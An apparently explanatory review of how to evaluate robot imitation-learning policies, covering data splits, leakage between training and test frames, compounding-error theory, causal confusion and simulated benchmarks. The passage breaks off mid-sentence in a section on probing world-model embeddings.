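# Testing robot policies on held-out interventions and changed scenes instead of neighbouring frames

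## Robot policies, their recorded data and the ways to split it

A robot policy is a program that turns camera images, sensor readings and, in many recent systems, a written instruction into robot movements. Many current policies are neural networks trained on recordings of people demonstrating a task with the robot. Policy evaluation estimates how well a policy will perform before anyone relies on it. The estimate depends on what the evaluator measures and on how much the test data differ from the training recordings. Consecutive frames of a recording are nearly identical, so a test set can look separate from the training data and still consist mostly of near-copies of it. Tests with a moved camera, a new room or an action that no demonstrator took differ more from the training data.

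### Learning from demonstrations

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trains an SO-101, a low-cost robot arm with six joints, to pick up a green ball from a board that also holds two red balls and drop it in a basket. To collect the data, a person steers the arm through the task by remote control while a fixed front camera and a wrist camera record 30 frames a second. With each frame, the computer stores the six joint positions and the person's command. A complete recording of one attempt is called an episode, a demonstration or a trajectory. The 25 episodes that Cowling kept for testing average 535 frames, or about 18 seconds. At that length, the 200 training episodes hold roughly 107,000 frames.

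During training, the network receives the images and joint positions from one moment of a recorded demonstration and outputs an action. An optimiser then adjusts the network's weights to bring that action closer to what the demonstrator did next. Researchers call this behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. A vision-language-action model (VLA) learns from demonstrations in the same way, but starts from a network already trained on large collections of images and text.

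Many policies output several actions at once, called an action chunk. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) introduced ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), which does this for a pair of arms. Each action in ACT is a set of target joint positions for the next time step, which a fast controller inside the motors tracks. The network predicts a sequence of these actions from the current images. The main difficulty described in the paper is compounding error, in which earlier mistakes carry the arm into positions outside the training data. In Cowling's experiments, the robot executes 100 steps (3.3 seconds) of an ACT chunk before computing a new one. It executes 50 steps for SmolVLA and π0.5, both VLAs, and 24 for Diffusion Policy, which starts from random noise and refines it into a chunk in stages.

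### Offline scores and closed-loop success

An offline score measures error on recorded data, without letting the policy act. The evaluator feeds the policy frames from recordings kept out of training and compares the output with what the demonstrator did. Cowling's version, action error, is a mean absolute difference:

$$\text{action error} = \frac{\sum_{n,h,j}\left|a_{nhj}-\hat{a}_{nhj}\right|}{N \cdot H \cdot J}$$

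The sum runs over every scored frame n, every step h that the robot would execute before re-planning, and every joint j. N, H and J are the numbers of frames, steps and joints, and â and a are the predicted and demonstrated actions. Errors grow as the policy predicts further ahead, so an average over 100 steps is not directly comparable to an average over 24.

Many papers instead report validation loss, which is the training objective computed on held-out recordings. For ACT, this loss measures error in the predicted actions. Diffusion Policy is trained by adding noise to a demonstrated chunk of actions and having the network predict that noise, so its loss measures error in the predicted noise, averaged over all noise levels, rather than error in the action finally sent to the motors.

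Closed-loop success is measured in rollouts, which are runs where the policy itself controls a real or simulated robot. Each action changes what the cameras record next, and therefore the policy's next input. Cowling began every rollout with the arm at rest and the balls in one of ten standard placements, allowed 30 seconds, and gave the run one of five labels: success, never started, never located the ball, grip failed, or another failure. The success rate is the share of rollouts labelled success.

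That share means little without a written criterion for success. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate above the table, and tip the cup over while setting it down. Two called the run a failure and the third called it a success. They ask researchers to set the criterion in advance and to control the initial conditions, meaning the objects and their positions, the lighting and the camera locations.

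### From single frames to unseen kinds of change

Before an evaluator computes any score, someone has to decide what counts as unseen. The table lists the choices from most lenient to strictest, using the 200 recordings of the ball task as the example.

| Split | Test material in the ball example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Frame-level | Single frames, picked at random from all 200 recordings | Can the policy fill in gaps in runs it has seen? |
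| Episode-level | 40 whole recordings from the same board and cameras | Can it manage a fresh run in the same place? |
| Scene-level | The same task on another table in another room | Can it handle a new room? |
| Task-level | A different job, such as putting the ball in a drawer | Can it do something nobody demonstrated? |
| Perturbation-family | Moved cameras, with no camera moves of any size in training | Can it cope with a kind of change that training never included? |

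A frame-level split shuffles all 107,000 frames and sets aside, say, a fifth for testing. The chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so 96% of test frames are one-thirtieth of a second from a training frame. With 100-step chunks, two adjacent frames also share 99 of their 100 target actions. Scores from such a split are therefore too high.

An episode-level split keeps each recording whole. Cowling recorded 225 episodes and set 25 aside before training, drawing them from all nine recording batches because the lighting differed slightly between batches. *Cross-Embodiment Causal Transfer from Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) splits its robot demonstrations by trajectory before cutting them into the short windows that the network receives. Cutting the windows first and then shuffling them would in effect produce a frame-level split.

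Whole held-out recordings can still lie close to the training data. Cowling worked out the ball positions from the camera images. With 12 training episodes, the median distance from a held-out position of the green ball, which is 29 mm across, to the nearest training position was 19 mm. With 200 episodes, it was 5 mm.

Splitting the episodes by position makes the test harder. Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn*, divided clips at the median distance of the target object from its average position. They fitted linear readouts of a vision network's features on the inner half, then scored the readouts on held-out episodes from both halves. The network itself was not restricted to the inner half. On the ball board, the equivalent would be to train on balls near the middle and test on balls near the rim.

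Cowling's episodes all come from one set-up in one laboratory, so no split of them can provide a scene-level test. That would require moving the arm and recording episodes elsewhere. Changing the scene is easier in simulation. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) combines 50 floor plans with 50 styles to make 2,500 simulated kitchens for pretraining, and holds out ten target kitchens whose fixtures, appliances and textures do not appear in the pretraining kitchens.

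RoboCasa365 also has 16 multi-step tasks that are absent from the pretraining data, so it can be split by task. In one experiment, the policies attempt these tasks in the pretraining kitchens. The order in the table is therefore a rule of thumb, since a test can hold out tasks while reusing places from the pretraining data.

A perturbation family is a group of changes of the same kind. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) uses five: background, lighting, distracting objects, table texture and camera pose. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the LIBERO-plus benchmark, which has seven. Testing on one new camera angle after training on twenty others is a weaker test than withholding all camera moves from training. Confirming that a family is absent from the training data also takes some checking. In Cowling's data, the lighting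 varied slightly from batch to batch, and the front camera shifted by about 5 mm relative to the grid between the fourth and fifth batches. The training recordings therefore contain small examples of two families that an evaluator might have assumed were new.

An evaluator can choose the split and the score independently. For example, they can compute an offline score on recordings from a new room, or run closed-loop rollouts in the nominal condition, the ordinary setting close to the training data.

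### What "intervention" means

Evaluators can also test a policy in situations outside its training recordings by changing the task, the run or the robot. Papers call each of these changes an "intervention".

An intervention deliberately changes one factor of the task and leaves the rest alone. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction in a simulated block-stacking task from green on yellow to yellow on green, and kept the scene, camera, robot and success check the same. A change made before the rollout and then held fixed is a static shift. Static shifts also happen by accident. Cowling's robot worked in ordinary room light of 117 to 394 lux, although the demonstrations were recorded at roughly 500 lux. The cleanest way to measure a factor's effect is with paired rollouts, which share a start state and random seed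 and differ only in that factor. On hardware the pairing is approximate because, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out, nobody can reproduce the exact conditions of a physical run.

A runtime intervention disturbs a rollout in progress, for example when someone slides the ball 10 cm to the left while the gripper is descending, or replaces the instruction halfway through. A long action chunk can delay the policy's reaction. A policy that executes 100 steps before processing a new image can keep moving towards the ball's old position for up to 3.3 seconds.

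Interfering with the robot means setting its actions to something the demonstrator did not do. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, use the word in this sense for world models, learned models that predict what will follow from given actions. They take their notation from causal inference and write

$$P(o_{t+1:t+H} \mid h_t, do(a_{t:t+H-1}))$$

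for the probability of the observations o over the next H steps when someone sets the actions a from outside and holds the history h fixed. Without the *do* term, the expression describes only what tends to follow such a history in the recorded data.

In the ball task, if demonstrators always close the gripper once it surrounds the ball, a model can correctly predict that the ball will be lifted without using the action. Testing the model on other actions requires returning to the same starting history several times and executing a different sequence each time, such as closing the gripper, keeping it open, or closing it 3 cm too far to the left. Each executed sequence is called an action branch.

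Companies that operate robots also use "intervention" to mean a person taking the controls from a running policy, usually to prevent or repair a failure. Staff count these takeovers during operation. The takeovers are not designed as test conditions, and counting them measures something different from the tests described above.

### Four simulated benchmarks

Much of the published evidence comes from four benchmarks that run policies in a physics simulator instead of on a real robot and use a program to check for success.

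*LIBERO* (2023) began as a benchmark for lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and should not forget the earlier ones. It has four suites. The ten tasks in LIBERO-Spatial all require placing a bowl on a plate, with two identical bowls that differ only in location. Each of the ten tasks in LIBERO-Object involves picking and placing a different object. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout fixed and varies the goal. LIBERO-100 has 90 short tasks and ten long ones, which papers usually report as LIBERO-Long. Human operators supplied 50 demonstrations per task. In the ordinary protocol, as Jiang and colleagues describe it, researchers train one policy per suite and run 50 rollouts per task, or 500 per suite. Because training and test share the same tasks, the protocol comes closest to an episode-level split with closed-loop scoring. Reported scores are now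 near the maximum.

*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) places a robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a button, a light switch and three coloured blocks. Its four scenes, A to D, differ in their textures and in the positions of the door, drawer, button and switch. The desk, the robot and the fixed camera stay in place. Three people recorded about 24 hours of "play" data, six hours per scene, by moving things around without a set task, and the environment detects 34 tasks automatically. Researchers can train and test a policy in one scene, train it in all four and test it in one of them, or train it in A, B and C and test it in D. *RoVer* (2025) describes the last option, ABC→D, as the standard setting. This option holds out a whole scene, but the change is mild because every element of D also occurs somewhere in the training scenes.

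CALVIN's score is the average number of instructions a policy completes in a chain of five. The policy receives 1,000 chains, with up to 360 control steps (12 seconds) for each instruction, and a chain ends at the first failure. If three chains end after five, two and zero completed instructions, the score is 7/3, or 2.33 out of 5. As Ma and colleagues point out, the policy attempts later instructions only after succeeding at earlier ones, and the state of the desk carries over, so the score can't be compared directly with a success rate over separate episodes.

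SimplerEnv, which Li and colleagues call SIMPLER, uses simulation to test policies trained on real recordings. It imitates two real set-ups, Google's mobile robot and the small WidowX arm. The Google tasks are picking up a Coke can, moving one object near another, opening and closing drawers, and putting an apple in a drawer. The WidowX tasks are putting a spoon on a towel, a carrot on a plate, a green block on a yellow one, and an eggplant in a basket. The Visual Matching protocol places a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and matches the textures of the objects and the arm to the real ones. Variant Aggregation instead averages results over many altered versions of the scene. Like many papers, *GIFT* (2026) uses both protocols for the Google robot and only Visual Matching for the WidowX. Each WidowX task has only 24 fixed start states, 96 in all, and some teams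 run each state several times.

RoboCasa, the predecessor of RoboCasa365, simulates kitchen tasks. *Towards Fusing Point Cloud and Visual Representations for Imitation Learning* (2025) lists 120 kitchens, over 2,500 objects in 150 categories and 25 basic tasks, such as opening doors, turning knobs and pressing buttons. Evaluations usually leave out navigation and use the other 24 tasks. Jiang and colleagues follow a protocol that trains the policy on 50 human demonstrations per task and tests it in 50 rollouts per task, or 1,200 in total. The rollouts use five fixed combinations of floor plan and style, with object models from a separate test set.

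## What theory says about scoring a policy on frames like those it trained on

An offline score can mislead for two unrelated reasons. When the test frames come from the same episodes as the training frames, a policy can score well by memorizing those episodes. Splitting the data by episode prevents this, but the score still measures the policy only in situations that the demonstrator reached. In deployment, the policy has to act in situations that its own earlier actions produced, and the training data may not cover them.

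### Near-copies in the test set

If an evaluator sets aside a random 10% of frames instead of the 20% in the earlier example, the share of test frames with at least one neighbour in the training set rises from 96% to 99%. At 30 frames a second, neighbouring frames are 33 milliseconds apart. For 81% of the test frames (0.9 × 0.9), both neighbours are in the training set.

A lookup table with no knowledge of the task can score well under these conditions. It stores every training image with the command the demonstrator gave, and for a test image it returns the command of the most similar stored image. If a joint is turning at 30 degrees a second, the command changes by 1 degree between frames, so the table is wrong by about 1 degree. Averaging the commands from the frames just before and after cancels this error at constant speed, and leaves only about 0.03 degrees if the joint is accelerating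 at 60 degrees per second squared. But if someone moved the ball to a new place, the table would return commands from whichever recording looked most similar, and the gripper would close where the ball lay in that recording.

*On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) uses "leakage" for any flow of illegitimate information into training. The extreme case it describes is a nearest-neighbour model tested on its own training samples, which gets every answer right. A milder case occurs in brain-imaging studies that include twins. Putting one twin in the training set and the other in the test set is like testing on a noisy duplicate, and it gives higher accuracy than keeping families together. Adjacent video frames resemble each other far more closely than the brain scans of twins do.

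The mistake also occurs in published work on video. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, examined a system that recognises ten rescue gestures from drone footage. Liu and Szirányi, who developed it, recorded six people, split the samples 90/10 at random, and reported over 99% accuracy on both parts. Each person accounts for about 17% of the data, so a 10% test set could not hold all of even one person's samples, and the random split put the same people in the training and test sets. The result therefore doesn't show whether the system would recognise gestures from someone it hadn't trained on.

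Varga also treats the published learning curves as evidence of leakage, because test accuracy runs slightly above training accuracy. This argument is weaker, since common training software averages training accuracy over a whole pass through the data, while the network is still improving, and this can produce the same pattern. Varga did not retrain the system with different people in the training and test sets, so the size of the inflation remains unknown. The next section covers experiments that measured such inflation on other data by splitting the same recordings in different ways.

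### Differences between episodes

A toy model makes it possible to calculate which part of the error a frame-level split conceals. Let the demonstrator's command at frame *t* of episode *i* be

$$a_{it} = f(x_{it}) + b_i + e_{it}$$

Here x is the visible position of the arm and the ball, and f is a rule that holds in every episode. The offset b is specific to each episode (perhaps the operator held the gripper a little to the left) and has variance τ² across episodes, while e is frame-to-frame noise with variance σ². Each episode also has a recognisable background, such as a particular shadow or cable position. Assume that the network has learned f perfectly and can identify a frame's episode from its background.

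Under a frame-level split, the training set contains m other frames from the same episode. The network can average them to estimate the offset, and its expected squared error on a test frame is

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

Under an episode-level split, the background is new and the network has no information about the offset. The best it can do is guess the average offset of the k training episodes. Leaving out a negligible term, the expected squared error becomes

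$$\sigma^2+\tau^2\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

With σ = 1 degree, τ = 3 degrees and 200 episodes of 535 frames, and a tenth of the data held out for testing, the root-mean-square error is 1.0 degrees under the frame-level split and 3.2 degrees under the episode-level split. If the offsets varied by 10 degrees instead of 3, the frame-level error would still be 1.0 degrees, but the episode-level error would rise to about 10.1 degrees.

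In practice, some offsets depend on things the policy could learn to use, such as the ball's position. With enough episodes, a policy might learn that relation, and its episode-level error would then fall. Its frame-level error would stay close to 1 degree, so a frame-level score can't show whether a policy has learned the relation or memorised the recordings.

### Counting episodes instead of frames

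Keeping episodes whole removes this bias, but an evaluator can still overstate the precision of the result by treating every frame as an independent case. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

In this formula, n is the number of test frames, m is now the number of frames per episode, and r is the correlation between the scores of two frames from the same episode. Cowling's 25 test episodes contain 13,372 frames. If r is 0.5, these frames are equivalent to about 50 independent cases, and the true standard error is about 16 times what it would be if every frame were independent. Recording at 60 frames a second would double the number of frames, but they would still be equivalent to about 50 independent cases. If r were 0.1, the number of independent cases would be about 246, and if r were 1, it would be 25, one for each episode.

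The formula treats all pairs of frames in an episode as equally correlated. Real correlations weaken as frames get further apart, so the result is only approximate. A simpler approach is to calculate one score per episode and estimate the uncertainty from the spread of the 25 scores.

Adding test frames to a frame-level split makes the error estimate more precise but leaves it biased, because the split doesn't measure error on new episodes. Testing on twenty-five whole held-out episodes gives a rough estimate of the error on new episodes from the same set-up, and recording more episodes improves that estimate.

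Dependence between frames also limits training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that the standard guarantee on a policy's prediction error improves with the number of recorded trajectories but not with their length, even when the learner only has to choose between two candidate policies. In the worst case, the extra frames in a longer recording add no independent evidence.

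### Less obvious leaks

Training data can leak into the test set even when the split looks careful. *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) discusses sensor recordings cut into overlapping windows, which can put identical stretches of signal in both training and test data. For a policy that predicts 100 actions at a time, two windows that start up to 99 frames apart share at least one target action. If a team trains on the first part of every episode and tests on the last part, it needs to discard at least 99 starting frames between the two parts to avoid shared targets. Even then, the background and ball position will be the same in both parts.

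Augmentation causes a similar problem. Teams often enlarge a data set by cropping images, changing colours or re-rendering a demonstration with a different background. If they do this before splitting the data, versions of one source episode can end up in both the training and test sets. A thousand episodes generated from 50 demonstrations still have only 50 sources, and every version has to be in the same part of the split as its source. Apicella and colleagues also describe overlap through pretraining, where people whose data helped pretrain a medical model reappear in its test set. The equivalent check for a VLA is whether its pretraining data contained the test recordings.

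Separate recordings can also share a location. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) warn against placing nearly identical images from one driving sequence, or data from the same areas of a city, in different splits. The Cityscapes data set of street images avoids the second problem by assigning each city to a single split.

Choosing a checkpoint (a saved version of the network) on the test set inflates its score even when the training and test data don't overlap. If a team tests 20 checkpoints in 50 rollouts each, and all have a true success rate of 50%, the best will score about 63% on average through luck alone. Sasse and colleagues recommend nested cross-validation, which selects the model in an inner loop and measures its performance in an outer loop, on data not used for the selection. Apicella and colleagues prefer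 to call the problem evaluation bias rather than leakage, since nothing from the test set reaches the network's weights. Keeping the test set secret is only a partial protection because, as Abrecht and colleagues note, repeated submissions to a competition also reveal information about it. They cite evidence that the ranking of models can stay accurate even when the scores themselves become unreliable.

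A frame-level split is appropriate when the model only has to make predictions for frames from the same episodes as its training frames. Apicella and colleagues make this point about transductive learning, where a model makes predictions only for a fixed, known set of cases. For example, a laboratory might label the ball's position by hand in every tenth frame and use a model to fill in the rest. Hiding some of the hand labels at random is then a fair test, because the model will never have to label a new recording. This justification does not apply to a policy that controls a robot, because running the policy always produces a new episode.

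### States that the policy reaches by itself

Even without leakage between training and test data, an offline score averages only over states that the demonstrator visited. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed how this affects performance. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test inputs come independently from the same distribution, but this assumption fails once the policy's actions influence its inputs.

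Let a task last T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the demonstrator's states. If J is the expected total cost of a run, π* the demonstrator and π̂ the learned policy, then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The square arises because one mistake can spoil the rest of a run. At each step, the policy has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. After that, it may be in a situation that no demonstration covers and incur the full loss at every remaining step. Adding up these losses over all possible times for the first mistake gives roughly T²ε/2.

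Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen that shows quadratic growth for small ε. A predictor receives its own previous output as input. Its expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{2}$$

This count applies to an output with two possible values, where one error makes every later output wrong until another error reverses it. The same predictor makes only Tε mistakes if it receives the correct previous output each time, as in an offline test.

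Ross and colleagues also prove a bound that grows in proportion to T. It requires measuring ε on the states that the policy itself visits:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately. The table compares the results when the error rate is 0.1%, the demonstrator has no cost, and u = 5, meaning that the demonstrator can repair any mistake in at most five steps.

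| Steps in the task | Mistakes with correct inputs supplied | Mistakes in Kääriäinen's example | Quadratic bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18 | 40 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 92 | 250 | 2.5 |

The symbol ε stands for a different measurement in each of the two bounds. Offline scoring estimates ε on the demonstrator's states, which supports only the quadratic bound. Measuring ε on the policy's own states requires running the policy.

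Ross and colleagues proposed an interactive training method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), to make ε small on those states. A policy is first trained on ordinary demonstrations. The policy then runs, and the demonstrator labels each state it visits with the action they would have taken there. The policy is retrained on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. The linear guarantee holds after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. In their experiments, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

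The benefit depends on whether mistakes can be repaired. If the gripper drifts a few millimetres, a good demonstrator can bring it back, so u is small. But if the gripper knocks the ball off the board, the demonstrator can't recover the run, so u is as large as the number of steps remaining and the bound is quadratic again.

In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), Guan, Liu and colleagues write that comparing a self-driving car's planned path with a logged one often fails to measure how well the policy recovers from its own mistakes. Once the car leaves the path a human would have taken, it may meet states that are rare in the training data, and its errors can compound into a collision. To address this, ChauffeurNet's developers added synthetic perturbations to the early driving policy's training data to include examples of recovery.

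### When plain imitation avoids the quadratic cost

Foster and colleagues showed that quadratic growth in error can sometimes be avoided without interactive training. They compare whole runs, which are the same under the policy and the demonstrator until the two first disagree. The probability of at least one disagreement is therefore the same whichever is in control, so it can be estimated from the demonstrator's runs. If a policy matches the demonstrator at every step in 95% of runs, its success rate is at most 5 percentage points below the demonstrator's.

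A per-step average doesn't determine the probability that a run contains a disagreement. In a hundred runs of 100 steps each, a disagreement rate of 0.1% could mean one disagreement in each of ten runs, or ten in a single run. The probability is 10% in the first case and 1% in the second. If the loss on each run with a disagreement is at most 100, the expected loss is at most 10 in the first case, the same as the quadratic bound, and at most 1 in the second.

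The training result concerns policies that minimise logarithmic loss, a penalty that is large when the policy gave little probability to the demonstrator's action. Suppose that the total reward in a run lies between 0 and R, that the learner has n demonstrations, and that it chooses from a finite set Π of candidate policies. For a deterministic demonstrator, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

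where J now stands for expected reward instead of cost. The length of the task does not appear in the formula. With a million candidates, δ at 5%, a reward of 1 for success and 2,000 demonstrations, the policy's success rate is within 7 percentage points of the demonstrator's, whether the task takes 50 steps or 500. With 200 demonstrations, the guarantee weakens to 70 points, which is of little practical use. If every step can earn up to 1, R grows with the length of the task and the loss grows linearly.

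These results assume that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own and that each candidate uses the same parameters at every time step, as most neural network policies do. With separate parameters for each step, the quadratic dependence on task length returns in tasks that earn reward at every step. In the worst case, it also returns in those tasks when the demonstrator sometimes chooses different actions in the same state. Human operators vary in this way and often see things that the robot's cameras don't, so the guarantee for deterministic demonstrators may not apply to them, and the candidates may not include their policy.

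In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning, and the learned policy's losses did not grow with the length of the task. The researchers acknowledge that plain imitation is probably unstable in some practical settings, and that current theory is too coarse to explain when.

### Continuous actions

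Arguments that count exact agreements are also a problem for robots, because joint commands are continuous and a policy almost never reproduces one exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a simple function on the interval from 0 to 1. From n exact samples, a learner can estimate the function to within about 1/n and still be slightly wrong at almost every new point. The error rate in the earlier bounds would then be 100%, however close the predictions were.

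Their main result concerns systems that look easy to control. The system's response is smooth, any disturbance dies out exponentially, and the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic. Even so, there are families of such problems for which a learner can achieve an error of order εₙ on the demonstrator's states while its error in deployment, in the worst case, is at least

$$C\min\left\{1.05^{H}\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

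H is the number of steps, C is a constant, and L and M limit how steeply and how sharply the policy's output can change. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200, but the second term caps the total. The result applies to any method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth policy that uses only the current state, with at most a fixed amount of random noise.

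The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell the two systems apart. Both systems would be stable if the learner sent no commands, but then it would not be imitating either demonstrator. Any attempt to imitate them risks making small errors grow in one of the two systems. An evaluator with only similar recordings also cannot tell which system the robot is in.

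In a simulation of such a system, ordinary behaviour cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Sending random commands or none led to larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and in the end both did better than every learned policy.

This is a worst-case result, so it is compatible with Foster and colleagues' finding on the walking robot, which also has continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues list ways to avoid this result, since the theorem does not cover policies that output actions in chunks, change their output abruptly, or use randomness that depends on the state. Plain behaviour cloning also avoids severe compounding of errors if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. But if the system is unstable, no method that learns from expert demonstrations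 alone can avoid exponential error growth in every case.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove guarantees for two of these exceptions. If the system is stable without feedback from the policy, sufficiently long action chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially. They argue that many robot arms meet this condition because a fast low-level controller tracks each position command. For less stable systems, they add random noise to the demonstrator's actions in some recordings, so the data show how the demonstrator responds to small deviations. On a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate interactive methods.

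Stability may explain only part of why action chunking works. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues trained diffusion policies to predict 20 actions at a time on the 90 short LIBERO tasks. They then ran the same networks as delayed policies, which compute a new action at every step from an observation several steps old. The delayed policies succeeded as often as normal chunking or more often, so committing to a fixed sequence was not necessary. On held-out demonstrations, the human operators' actions were easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier, which suggests that people act partly on what they saw a moment ago. Lazzati and colleagues use validation error to analyse how well a policy fits the data, and say they do not treat it as a proxy for task success.

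### Causal confusion

A policy can also match the demonstrator's actions for the wrong reason, because the recordings show what the demonstrator did but not which parts of the image led to the decision. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) identified this as a basic problem of learning from demonstrations.

Suppose a lamp in the camera's view lights up whenever the operator of the ball-picking arm presses the button to close the gripper. A network can learn to close the gripper when the lamp is on. This rule will be right in every recording, including those kept out of training. When the policy runs by itself, nobody presses the button, so the lamp stays dark and the gripper never closes. More recordings with the same lamp would not help, because the lamp and the action would coincide in all of them.

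The most common misleading signal is the demonstrator's previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes how policies that receive past observations learn to repeat that action, and calls this the copycat problem. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) notes that successive actions in demonstrations are highly correlated, so copying gives a low training error.

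In a 535-frame episode, the operator closes the gripper once and opens it once. A policy that always repeats the previous gripper command is correct on 533 frames, or 99.6%, but if it starts a rollout with the gripper open, it will never close it. A later section describes real arms that fail in a similar way, by never starting to move. Giving a policy access to its previous command can therefore improve its offline score and lower its success rate.

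Foster and colleagues' whole-run measure would expose this policy, which makes two errors in every episode and so disagrees with the demonstrator in 100% of runs despite a frame error of 0.4%. An evaluator can look for the same problem offline by scoring the frames where the command changes separately from the rest. Neither method would catch the policy that relies on the lamp, because it makes no errors on the recordings. Detecting that reliance requires covering the lamp or letting the policy run.

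The proposed remedies differ mainly in how much intervention they need. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), De Haan and colleagues train policies for many possible causal structures, then use targeted interventions to find the right one. They tested this only in simplified settings. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) change only the system's starting state and use the results to mask features that do not influence the demonstrator. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks a feature that does influence the demonstrator, and they tried it on two small simulated control tasks. *Fighting Copycat Agents* assumes in advance that the previous action is the misleading signal, so its method needs no access to the environment during training. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses recordings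 of where people looked to steer the network's attention.

### Predicting the result of an action that someone sets

The *do* notation introduced earlier distinguishes what usually followed an action in the recordings from what would follow if a policy or planner chose that action itself. These can differ enough to change which action is better.

Suppose the ball is free in 100 of 200 episodes, and in the other 100 it is wedged against a ridge that the operator can see but the cameras can't. The operator mostly uses a fast grasp for free balls and a slow grasp for wedged ones.

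| Grasp | Success with a free ball | Success with a wedged ball | Success in the recordings | Success if used every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90% (90 episodes) | 30% (10 episodes) | 84% | 60% |
| Slow | 95% (10 episodes) | 60% (90 episodes) | 63.5% | 77.5% |

The slow grasp is better for both kinds of ball, but it looks worse in the recordings because the operator saved it for the difficult cases. A model trained on these images and actions would correctly predict an 84% success rate for the operator's fast grasps, and would be just as accurate on held-out episodes from the same operator. A robot that relied on this model would choose the fast grasp every time and succeed in 60% of attempts.

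Yu and colleagues give two conditions for estimating the effect of a chosen action from recordings alone. One is no hidden confounding, meaning that no unrecorded factor influences both the action and the outcome. In the example, recording the ridge with a sensor would meet this condition. An analyst could then calculate the success of each grasp separately for free and wedged balls, and average the results, weighted by the true share of each kind of ball.

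The recordings must also contain the relevant actions in the relevant situations, a condition called adequate action coverage. Only ten episodes in the example show a fast grasp on a wedged ball, so the 30% estimate would be imprecise. If the operator had never tried one, the recordings could not provide an estimate, however many episodes there were. Adding random noise to the demonstrator's commands, as Zhang and colleagues do, helps with both conditions because the random part of an action does not depend on anything the operator saw. But the noise only covers actions close to those the operator intended, and would not turn a slow grasp into a fast one.

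According to Yu and colleagues, fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop set-ups can satisfy the condition on confounding if the log contains everything the controller knew and every action it sent. If coverage is also adequate, an action has the same predicted effect whether it was observed or chosen. When a person steers the arm, whether the condition holds depends on what they could see, hear or feel that the log does not contain.

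World models trained on videos of people are further from meeting these conditions. The videos contain no robot commands, so another learned model must infer the actions, and its errors become part of the result. Yu and colleagues conclude that the effect of an action is generally not identifiable in this case, even if someone can reset the scene. Any test then measures the whole chain of models. For robots in partially observed or open settings, Yu and colleagues recommend measuring a model's errors on executed action branches.

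## Experiments that split the same data in different ways

Researchers can check whether the gap in the toy model occurs in practice by training the same kind of model on the same data and changing only the split. The studies below do this, or nearly do, with simulated control tasks, an animated film and recordings from cars.

### Reading velocity from camera images

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, studied world models that turn each camera image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and predict the next embedding from the current one and the action. They wanted to know whether the embeddings contain the velocity of the things in the image. To find out, they used a probe, a small model trained to read one quantity from the embeddings while the network that produces them stays frozen. If a linear probe can recover the velocity, the embeddings contain it in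 an easily usable form. The score is

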